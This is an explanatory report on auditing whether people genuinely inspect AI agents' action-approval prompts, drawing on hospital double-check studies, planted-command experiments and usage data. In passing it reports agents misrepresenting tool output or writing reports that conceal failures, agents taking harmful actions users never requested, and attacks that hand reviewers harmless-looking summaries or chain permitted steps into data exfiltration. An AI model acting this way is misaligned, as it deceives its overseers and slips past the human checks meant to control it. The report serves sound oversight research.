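In the Macquarie trial, nurses had a chance to find about 55 seeded errors per 100 doses, so they could soon have learned to expect them. Dangerous errors are much rarer in ordinary work, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. Airport security staff face an extreme version of it when they search thousands of bags for weapons. The screening system counters it by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images of real luggage.

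The main reason to test nurses in simulations is that a wrong dose planted in a real medicine cupboard could reach a patient, whereas fake images can't hurt anyone. Pharmacies have a little more freedom to plant errors because other people handle their work before it reaches the patient. ISMP describes a 2001 study that planted artificial errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. An independent double-check found 95% of them, regardless of workload or how far into the shift the staff were.

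To illustrate what double-checking can achieve, ISMP gives an example in which 10% of doses contain an error and the check catches 95% of those errors, leaving 0.5% of doses with an error. But 95% is at the top of the range ISMP reports. If the check caught a third of the errors, as in Douglass and colleagues' dose test, 6.7% of doses would still contain one.

The Macquarie trial required nurses to check independently. According to Westbrook, the nurses overwhelmingly said that this was not feasible on a busy ward and was not their normal practice. The trial is therefore good evidence about what independent checks can do when nurses make them, but weak evidence about the primed checks that most wards use.

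Simulations can make detection harder as well as easier. A nurse on a real ward may know the child, may have given the same medicine the day before, or may hear a parent say the syringe looks too full. A simulation might also leave out clues like those that finally exposed the dalteparin error.

### Two rates for the same check

An auditor needs to observe work to measure the *performance rate*, the share of due checks that people make as written. The auditor also needs to seed errors to measure the detection rate, the share of those errors that people catch when they make the check as written.

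Judging how well a check protects against errors requires both its performance rate and its detection rate, because staff may consistently follow a procedure that cannot find the errors that matter, or hardly ever make a check that can. For example, the 77.7% detection rate in the Macquarie trial is little evidence of current protection on the Sydney wards, where nurses made independent checks for only 1.0% of the doses that required them.

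*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study from 2025, measured both whether participants performed a double-check and whether they caught errors. They completed a median of only one of seven double-check items, yet detected or avoided a median of six of eight errors and hazards. The eight included tasks that people can do correctly without checking anything, such as drawing up the right volume, which 95% managed, so this result does not show that the double-check was unnecessary. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and the same proportion noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

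If a skipped check catches nothing, and errors are equally common whether or not staff make the check, the two rates combine as

share of errors caught = performance rate × detection rate.

Suppose staff perform a check 80% of the time and it finds 70% of errors when performed. It then catches 56% of all errors. Persuading staff to perform it every time would raise that to 70%. Redesigning it to find 90% of errors, with staff still performing it 80% of the time, would raise it to 72%.

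When the required check is a second check, the auditor should also measure how many errors one person finds alone. In the Macquarie trial, independent double-checking caught 77.7% of errors and single-checking caught 66.3%, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. If a ward independently double-checked half its doses and single-checked the rest, it would catch about 6 more errors per 100 than with single checks alone.

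The auditor should also count false alarms, because a checker who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs wrongly marked an average of 3.0 places as targets, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Those are few false alarms across 320 images, but on a ward each one could delay a medicine that a patient needs.

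## What studies have seen of people approving AI agent actions

Researchers have recorded developers' screens, tracked their eyes, planted dangerous requests and analysed usage records, but no published field study of software work appears to have counted how often people examine an AI agent's request before allowing it. A company whose staff approve agents' actions therefore has no such figure to compare itself with, whereas a hospital can use published audits to see how often nurses elsewhere double-check a dose.

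### Developers at work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, came closest to an observational audit of people approving agent actions. They watched 13 experienced developers over Zoom for 45 minutes each as they used agents on tasks they chose themselves. Five of the developers were working on production software. Nine, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Another three were working outside their expertise and did not necessarily read the code, but they kept track of the agent's decisions and tested the results. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and mainly asked the agent to explain things.

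The researchers wanted to describe how developers keep control of agents, not to measure how often they check, so "nine of 13" describes people's general approach rather than the share of requests they checked. The developers also thought aloud and answered questions as they worked. It would be awkward to click "allow" without reading while explaining each step to a stranger, so the nine may well have been more careful than usual. They were also reviewing changes to code, so it is unclear how closely they looked at requests to run commands.

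Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, watched 14 developers in Bangladesh use their own tools, but on an assigned application. The researchers also surveyed 116 developers, of whom 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure counts anyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't measure how often developers accept such code.

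### Screen recordings

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The sessions lasted up to two and a quarter hours.

Their coding scheme is useful for an auditor because it separates approving an agent's action from the inspection that should come first. Coders count each approval or rejection as an event. They time two activities separately, watching the agent work and inspecting its changes before accepting them. If a developer watches files scroll past for ten minutes, the coders therefore don't record that time as a review.

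One developer's software passed 112 of the 136 automated tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the work and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." This developer also left much of the checking to the agent, asking it to verify its own work in 29.5% of prompts. Another developer's software passed only 31 tests, but that developer scored 10 for explaining it. Working software is therefore poor evidence that the person who accepted it had checked it.

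The five developers who explained their work best spent about 27% of their time watching the agent, compared with about 11% for the other five. They asked the agent to check itself in 15.2% of their prompts, compared with 21.9% for the others. With ten people, either difference could easily be chance. Watching may help developers understand the work, or developers who already understand it may find it more worth watching.

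The analysis added up each developer's activities over the session without linking individual approvals to what came just before them. For example, a developer who approved 40 actions and spent 20 minutes reviewing output could have spent half a minute on each request or all 20 minutes on one large change. The researchers also caution that a pane can stay open while someone looks elsewhere, and that people can read without touching the mouse. An audit that used the same codes would need to put approvals and reviewing on one timeline.

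### Recordings with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people wore eye-tracking glasses while each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The remaining two contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

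The agent edited the file directly, so the study did not observe approval prompts. It captured people's decisions about whether to hand over finished code. This is still a good test of whether people examine an agent's work when nothing looks wrong.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed somewhat more, averaging 3.5 for missed defects and 4.1 for resolved ones.

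The researchers traced how far each person's checking got. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The person then had to notice that the result was wrong and fix the code.

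| Where checking ended | Tasks | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 | No |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | No |
| A test of a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 | No |
| Evidence of the defect appeared, but the person did not recognise it | 5 | No |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 | No |
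| The person found the defect with a specific test and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| The person fixed the defect by another route | 2 | Yes |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested a specific requirement. Yet participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so an observer who counted any extra check would have reported a rate of 92%, even though most of the defects remained at the end.

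After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed at about 92%. They seem to have checked better rather than more often. But some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, because seeing the results gave participants a reason to expect traps, as one said in an interview.

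The researchers had to judge the stage at which each attempt ended. Two coders agreed on 75% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.63, which is below the 0.7 that observers at the Sydney children's hospital had to reach. The total of 28 resolved defects is more reliable than the split between stages, but it depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the share resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

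#### What gaze and timing could show

Gaze did not reliably indicate a good check. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, their eyes settled on about seven more points per minute in the task they got right. These general measures of eye movement don't show whether it would help to know that someone had looked at the faulty line, although the pilots who looked at a wrongly set switch and saw the usual setting are a reason for caution. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish good checks from poor ones either.

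Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the gap arises because anyone who finds a defect then has to fix it. Participants who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% compared with 43%. An auditor who treated not typing as a sign of inattention could therefore mark down some of the most careful people.

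#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a while, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved about 40% of silent defects, so if vigilance had simply faded, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it dropped to 9%. Success may make people less careful than they were at the start, but the result could also arise because these six people were unrepresentative.

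### Planted requests

Two experiments tested approval prompts themselves, though they recorded little more than each person's answer.

The larger study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

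Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with people tiring of reading prompts, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it did not, the late group may have included more people who reached their fiftieth prompt quickly because they were not reading.

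The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Some may have noticed the command but allowed it because nothing in the test environment seemed worth protecting, and the experiment would count that as a miss. Anthropic also published the result in support of a change to its own product. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate in ordinary work, but the bias would have to be very large for the true rate to be reassuring.

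In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who did not work in software. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them. Participants allowed 94% of the requests for necessary actions and 40% of the requests for the others (96 of 238).

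Participants were selective about what they approved. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while 12 let it read their private messages and only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. An action that goes beyond the task is not necessarily harmful, since a participant may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to add. The 40% therefore mixes oversights with deliberate choices. Participants took about eight seconds per request on average, and the experiment does not show what they thought about in that time.

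Another 35 participants first set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each type of action, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, never do it, or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests they were shown (67%). This is higher than the 40% in the first group, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the participants' own rules determined which requests they saw. Still, the result suggests that people who choose to decide case by case will not necessarily refuse many requests.

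### What an approval rate means

Usage records come from ordinary work and cover far more people than any experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In an August 2026 article, the company put the figure at 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many people click through reflexively.

They may, but the rate alone cannot show it. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful:

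| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 970 | 940 of 970 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Developer A made no mistakes, while Developer B refused 30 harmless requests and allowed every harmful one. The approval rate is even less informative when harmful requests are rarer. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved them without reading would approve 100%.

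Yan's experiment shows the same problem with real answers. The participants who had to decide on every action approved about 73% of all requests, including 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones. Nobody could work out those two rates from the overall figure alone. Yan could calculate them only because he knew in advance which requests went beyond the task.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% of prompts is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer requests that deserved refusal, or the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic also does not say whether it calculated both figures in the same way.

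Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The plan rejections show that users are willing to refuse the agent. The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence that users neglect individual requests, because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting one may be a way of asking for a revision.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret because they include only the requests that people see. A developer who is tired of approving a routine command can choose "don't ask again", and later uses of that command are no longer counted. If the remaining requests are riskier and the developer refuses more of them, the approval rate will fall even though people are checking fewer actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25%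 of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed altogether.

Learning more from usage records requires judging the actions as well as counting the clicks. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures measure something that approval is supposed to prevent, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for all sessions.

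### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when it starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

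An interruption is good evidence that the user noticed something at that moment, but little evidence of whether they were paying attention during the other 91% of turns. Users also interrupt for different reasons. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help.

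Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more intervention, and the default settings at the time required new users to approve each action. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained would be more trusting. Users may still have shifted towards monitoring, but an auditor would have to watch them during automatic sessions to confirm it.

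The same study estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface. This is an upper limit, because the AI model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. Human involvement also doesn't mean that anyone approved the specific action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. Users had let actions run automatically in 80 cases, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports falling into both groups. Like hospital incident reports, these reports cannot show how often auto-approval causes trouble.

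### What people say about their own approvals

Surveys and interviews rely on self-reports rather than observation, but they can reveal habits and reasons that a log leaves out. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, allowing them to choose more than one answer. It found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the study said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

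The 47.7% looks high beside the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, but the two groups were different, and a person can read most requests carefully and still miss a dangerous one. In the survey, 76.6% also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, an audit that mostly samples routine requests will underestimate how carefully people check high-stakes ones.

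*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about approving seven types of AI agent action. 21% said they often approved, without close review, requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, and 36% said the same of requests to access the internet and outside services. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types.

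The survey also found no clear link between reviewing code carefully and reviewing actions carefully. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 65 of 97 (67%) did. The data are compatible with a moderate difference in either direction (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so a manager can't assume that a careful code reviewer also reads the approval prompts. This may explain why Huang and colleagues observed careful reviewers even though usage records show high approval rates.

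The 61% figure needs careful interpretation because it includes developers who were lax about only one of the seven types of action. For each type taken alone, the share of all respondents was well below 61%. Respondents also decided for themselves what "often" and "close review" meant.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Hearing about problems is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about problems and to approve actions quickly, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Better-informed developers may also be more willing to admit that they skip close review.

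For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with it, and reviewed the result. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation applies less to agents that now work for hours.

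Some developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the result, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the same assumption let silent defects through. Others assumed the agent had followed its plan. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Even a careful review of the result cannot stop a harmful command, because the command has already run.

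A log of the agent's actions would at least let developers find such a command afterwards and compare their habits with how they describe them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of respondents said they required approvals or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. At least four in ten therefore relied on approvals or warnings without any routine way to find out what they had let through.

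## Auditing human approvals of agent actions step by step

An organisation can follow nine steps to audit how often its staff examine an agent's requests. Studies of people using agents support some of the steps, and the rest are inferences from cockpits and hospital wards. Nobody has published a field audit of approvals that used all nine.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what a real check consists of for each class of action | Evidence: in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many extra checks could not have revealed the defect |
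| 2. List what would be visible if someone made the check | Evidence: Qiao and colleagues coded similar actions from screen recordings |
| 3. Choose live observation or session review | Inference from hospitals and cockpits |
| 4. Agree on consent, confidentiality and no discipline | Inference from LOSA, where the support is mostly experience and pilots' opinions |
| 5. Train coders on shared clips | Evidence: two researchers reached good agreement on recordings of developers |
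| 6. Sample by person, risk and time of day | Mostly inference, with some evidence that people refuse less as a session goes on |
| 7. Code each approval | Inference: the codes are adapted from ward studies and untested |
| 8. Ask the approver what the action would do | Evidence for whole programming tasks, inference for single approvals |
| 9. Report the result | Inference from LOSA |

### Defining a real check

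An instruction to "review each request" gives a coder nothing to look for. A usable standard names what the person has to find out, which also makes it possible to list the visible signs. These examples are invented:

| Action | What the person has to establish | What a coder could see |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | The changed lines do what the task requires and nothing else | They open the comparison of old and new text and go through all of it |
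| Running a script | Which files, accounts or websites the script will affect | They open the script, or try it first on a copy of the data |
| Deleting files | Which files will go, and whether a backup exists | They list the matching files and look up the latest backup |
| Sending a message | Who will receive it, and everything it contains | They open the full text and attachments, and verify the address |

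*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a spreadsheet, with permission, and later asks to email the spreadsheet to a supplier as "the weekly figures." Each request looks harmless, and only someone who finds out where the spreadsheet's contents came from will see the problem. The written check for outgoing messages should therefore cover the source of their contents.

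The same paper cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Auditors should compare the text of each approval prompt with the log of what the agent did, because a person can't be blamed for missing something the prompt did not contain.

The check should also establish whether the action fits the task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* considered this when deciding what to allow. A developer who asked an agent to correct a spelling mistake has good reason to refuse its request to reorganise the folder, even if that would do no damage.

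Before adopting the standard, the organisation can test it on a few past requests that somebody should have refused. If a person could follow every step and still approve them, the standard is too weak.

### Recordings, consent and coders

Session review suits most approvals because they take seconds, happen on a screen and may be hours apart. A few live sessions are still worthwhile at the start because an observer in the room may learn that people check scripts on a second monitor or ask a colleague. The organisation can then add those signs to its list before anyone starts coding.

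The recording has to begin well before the approval. A developer may read a script an hour before approving it, and an auditor who sees only the last few seconds will wrongly conclude that the developer never read it. Auditors can watch the two minutes before each approval and the minute after it, and search the editor's history for earlier times the developer opened the same file.

LOSA's protections for pilots are a sensible model for the agreement with staff. They include a signed promise not to discipline anyone. Klinect and colleagues recommend giving every pilot a copy well before the audit, then asking a few pilots at random whether they have heard of it and what it is for. A company could do the same with its developers.

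Approval logs usually contain usernames, a problem that LOSA avoids. Someone outside the approvers' line of management should replace the usernames with codes before anyone watches a recording. The agreement should also cover what happens if a coder notices a leaked password or a damaged database. The coder could tell the system's owner what needs repairing without saying who approved the action.

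Qiao and colleagues' method is a good model for training coders. Two researchers coded some recordings separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. They then each coded the same 20% of the video and reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement. They divided the remaining recordings between them only after that.

Coders of approvals could aim for the same figure but may find it harder to reach. Qiao and colleagues' coders recorded visible activities, whereas deciding whether a test could reveal a particular danger requires understanding the software. Dissanayake and colleagues' coders, who judged the purpose of people's messages and tests, reached a kappa of only 0.63.

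### Choosing which approvals to code

The auditor should sample from a list of every action that required a human check, including those that ran without a prompt. The auditor can select people with probability proportional to the number of actions listed under their name, then draw ten actions at random for each person selected. This gives every action the same chance of entering the sample.

The auditor should cover different times of day and oversample risky actions if they are rare. The sample should also include late parts of long sessions, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Someone who has not seen the recordings should assign the risk level, because a coder who has just watched a developer click through a request may be tempted to call it routine.

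### Six codes for an approval

Each action gets one code. The examples are again invented.

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect inspected | Before approving, the person examines what the action will do, as the written standard requires | A developer opens a deletion script, lists the 14 files it matches, finds the backup and approves |
| Request read only | The request is in view long enough to read, but the person examines nothing else | A developer spends eight seconds on a prompt to run a script and never opens the script |
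| Approved on the agent's own summary | The person relies on the agent's description of the action | The agent writes "this only adds a column", and an analyst approves without expanding the database command |
| Approved unread | The approval comes too quickly for anyone to have read the request, or while another window covers it | A developer approves an unfamiliar 40-line command in under a second |
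| Approved after the action had taken effect | The sign-off comes later than the action | An agent sends an email at 10:02, and a manager marks it as approved at 10:40 |
| Covered by a standing rule | An earlier permission lets the action run without a new decision | A developer chooses "don't ask again" for a tool on Monday, and the agent uses it to upload a file on Thursday |

Some approvals fit more than one coding rule. Coders should first decide whether a standing rule applied or the sign-off came too late. For all other approvals, they should record the most thorough examination the recording shows. They also need a "cannot tell" code, since forcing them to guess would hide how much the recordings leave out.

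The distinction between "request read only" and "approved unread" is the least reliable. A prompt can stay on the screen while the person looks at their phone, so "request read only" means that the person had time to read the request, and fewer people may have read it than the count suggests. It is easier to distinguish reading a request from inspecting its effect, because opening a file or listing its contents leaves a visible trace.

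For actions under a standing rule, the coder should find the approval that created the rule and record whether the person inspected anything at the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A rule that someone created after reading the tool's documentation deserves more confidence than one created to stop the interruptions.

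### Whether the agent's summary primes the check

A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "this is 5 units" primes the colleague who checks it, and an agent that describes its own command similarly primes the person who approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It also describes agents that misrepresent the output of their tools or write reports that conceal failures. A person who relies on an agent's summary may therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

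An attacker may also have caused the mistake. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that present human reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. The summary would then be less trustworthy than the rest of the request.

An agent could show a person the command it wants to run without describing it. The command is like the syringe, which the second nurse has to see, and the description is like the first nurse's remark. This answers the objection that an agent has to tell people what it wants to do, so every approval would count as primed and the label would be useless.

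A better objection is that summaries can help. People can rarely tell a command's purpose from the command alone, and someone who has read "this only adds a column" knows what to look for and may more quickly notice a line that deletes one. This is a good reason to keep summaries, but it applies only if the person then looks at the command.

Calling an approval a "primed check" can also overstate how much checking took place. In the Sydney ward study, the second nurse in a primed check still had to complete the visible steps, such as comparing the medicine with the chart. An analyst who clicks "approve" after reading only the agent's sentence has not made any such comparison.

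It therefore makes sense to record priming separately from the six codes. If a person reads the agent's summary and then inspects the effect, the code is "effect inspected", with a note that the check was primed. If they read only the summary, the code is "approved on the agent's own summary", which counts as a missed check.

The same reasoning applies when a person asks the agent to check its own work. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can look like verification without providing an independent judgement. They accept that tests written by an agent can be useful if the person understands what they cover and can interpret the results. Coders should therefore count such a test as inspection only if the person examines both its coverage and its results.

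### Asking the approver afterwards

A recording can't show whether an approver understood what they saw, so the auditor should ask them, "What would this action have changed?" Qiao and colleagues asked developers a similar question after each task and graded the answers from 0 to 4 against the code each developer had submitted. Saying that the solution worked earned no credit as an explanation. An answer scored 1 if it got a central mechanism wrong and 3 if it explained the mechanism correctly but without much breadth or detail.

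An auditor could adapt the scale to a single approval by scoring the approver's account of the action's effect: 0 for no account, 1 for a wrong one, 2 for one with an important omission, 3 for a correct account of the main effect, and 4 for one that also explains what could go wrong and how to undo it. Someone who knows the software should grade the answers against the log.

The interview should take place soon after the person's last sampled approval, before they forget it. A poor answer a few minutes later is fairly strong evidence that the person did not understand the action. A good answer is weaker evidence that they did, because they may have worked it out during the interview. The answers should not change the codes, which describe what people did before approving.

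Judging by Dissanayake and colleagues' results, asking people how confident they were would add little. Participants' ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who rated themselves as generally thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others.

### An invented audit of 400 approvals

Suppose a company requires staff to inspect the effect of any agent action that runs a script, deletes data or sends something outside the company. Auditors select 40 people and code ten approvals from each. The company's log shows a sign-off for all 400 approvals, because it attributes actions allowed by a standing rule to the person who created the rule.

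| Code | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effect inspected | 88 | 22% |
| Request read only | 116 | 29% |
| Approved on the agent's own summary | 64 | 16% |
| Approved unread | 72 | 18% |
| Approved after the action had taken effect | 12 | 3% |
| Covered by a standing rule | 28 | 7% |
| Cannot tell | 20 | 5% |

The signed record gives 100%, and the audit gives

88 ÷ 400 = 22%.

If the 400 approvals were independent, the margin of error would be

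1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400) = 4.1 percentage points.

But each person contributed ten. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's approvals, the sample-size multiplier is 1.9, and the margin grows by its square root:

4.1 × √1.9 = 5.6 percentage points.

Assuming a correlation of 0.1, the 95% range is therefore about 16% to 28%. If six people had inspected all ten of their actions and everyone else about 8% of theirs, the correlation would be roughly 0.6 and the range would widen to about 12% to 32%.

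The company can conclude that staff did not visibly inspect the effect of most of the actions they signed for. Even if all 20 uncodable cases were proper inspections, the inspection rate would be only 27%. If the recording made people more careful, the usual rate is lower still.

The company can't conclude that the other 78% of approvals were mistakes, since most of the actions were probably harmless. The 22% also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions staff would stop. That depends on whether an inspection reveals the danger, which it would have to test with seeded errors.

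The sample also contains no refused requests, so the audit leaves out successful checks in which a person inspected a request, found a problem and refused it. To find out how often people inspect requests in general, the auditors would have to sample refused requests too.

The auditors should break down the 88 inspections by person and type of action before anyone decides on a remedy. Before publishing, they should review doubtful cases with staff who know the procedure, as airlines do after a LOSA. The published report should include the definitions, the number of people who declined and the agreement between coders, but no results for groups so small that colleagues could identify someone.

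### How these audits go wrong

Many of the likely failures leave signs in data that the company already has:

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| People take more care because of the recording | They take longer to approve requests than they did in the weeks before |
| The people who agree to take part are unusually careful | In the log, those who declined approve similar requests faster |
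| Coders miss checks that people made earlier or on another screen | People coded as "approved unread" can explain the action's effect |
| Coders count any activity as inspection | People coded as "effect inspected" can't explain the action's effect |
| Coders' standards drift | They give different codes when they watch early clips again |
| Standing rules remove actions from the sample | The log of agent actions contains many that are missing from the auditors' list |
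| Staff learn to satisfy the coders | The inspection rate rises, but people close each file after a second or two |
| Staff stop trusting the promise of no discipline | More people decline to take part |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, approvals may take longer during the audit because the requests happen to be harder, so the auditor should compare similar requests.

### Objections to watching approvers

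**Workplace surveillance.** Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks to record their screens. A recording is also more threatening than a LOSA observer's notes, because a manager who breaks the agreement could replay it years later. The organisation can reduce the risk by keeping only the clips around sampled approvals, deleting them after coding and letting staff representatives verify the deletion. If staff still distrust the arrangement, live observation by a colleague may be better.

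Eye movements and heart rate revealed little in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so there is little reason to collect more intrusive data of this kind. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces as a banned practice, so a company should not use software to infer boredom from an approver's face. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the law allows AI systems to infer physical states such as fatigue, but that fatigue and emotion can be hard to separate.

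Recordings of a developer's screen may capture passwords, customer records or private messages, and thieves could steal the stored clips. Auditors can reduce these risks by recording only the agent's window and the files related to the request, and by keeping the clips on a machine without internet access. Masking sensitive text is riskier for the audit because it can hide what the person was supposed to check. For the most sensitive work, an observer with the right clearance can watch live and write down only the codes.

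The invented audit would produce 20 hours of video, at three minutes per approval. Coding a fifth of it twice adds four hours of footage. If pausing and looking up files makes coding take three times as long as the footage, coding alone takes 72 hours, or about two weeks for one person. Live observation would take 20 working days if each of the 40 people gave ten relevant approvals in half a day.

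Langer and colleagues see a similar trade-off in testing human oversight for legal compliance. Checklists are easy to use but may not show whether the oversight works, while empirical tests need time and expertise. They suggest starting with a checklist and turning to testing where the results are unclear. For approvals, an easy first step is to search the log for long, unfamiliar commands that people approved within a second. If there are thousands, the company already knows it has a problem and may not need a precise rate.

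The most serious objection to the codes themselves is that some approvals are rightly given without study. A developer who has run the same harmless command a hundred times gains nothing by studying it again. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

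Many actions need little or no checking, and the written standard should allow for that. If reading a short command is enough to judge its effect, the coder should count reading it as a complete check. Actions that need no human check do not belong in the sample, but the organisation should decide in advance which actions those are. People who decide at the moment of approval may be tired, or may not know that a routine-looking email contains the morning's customer list.

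### What the EU AI Act requires

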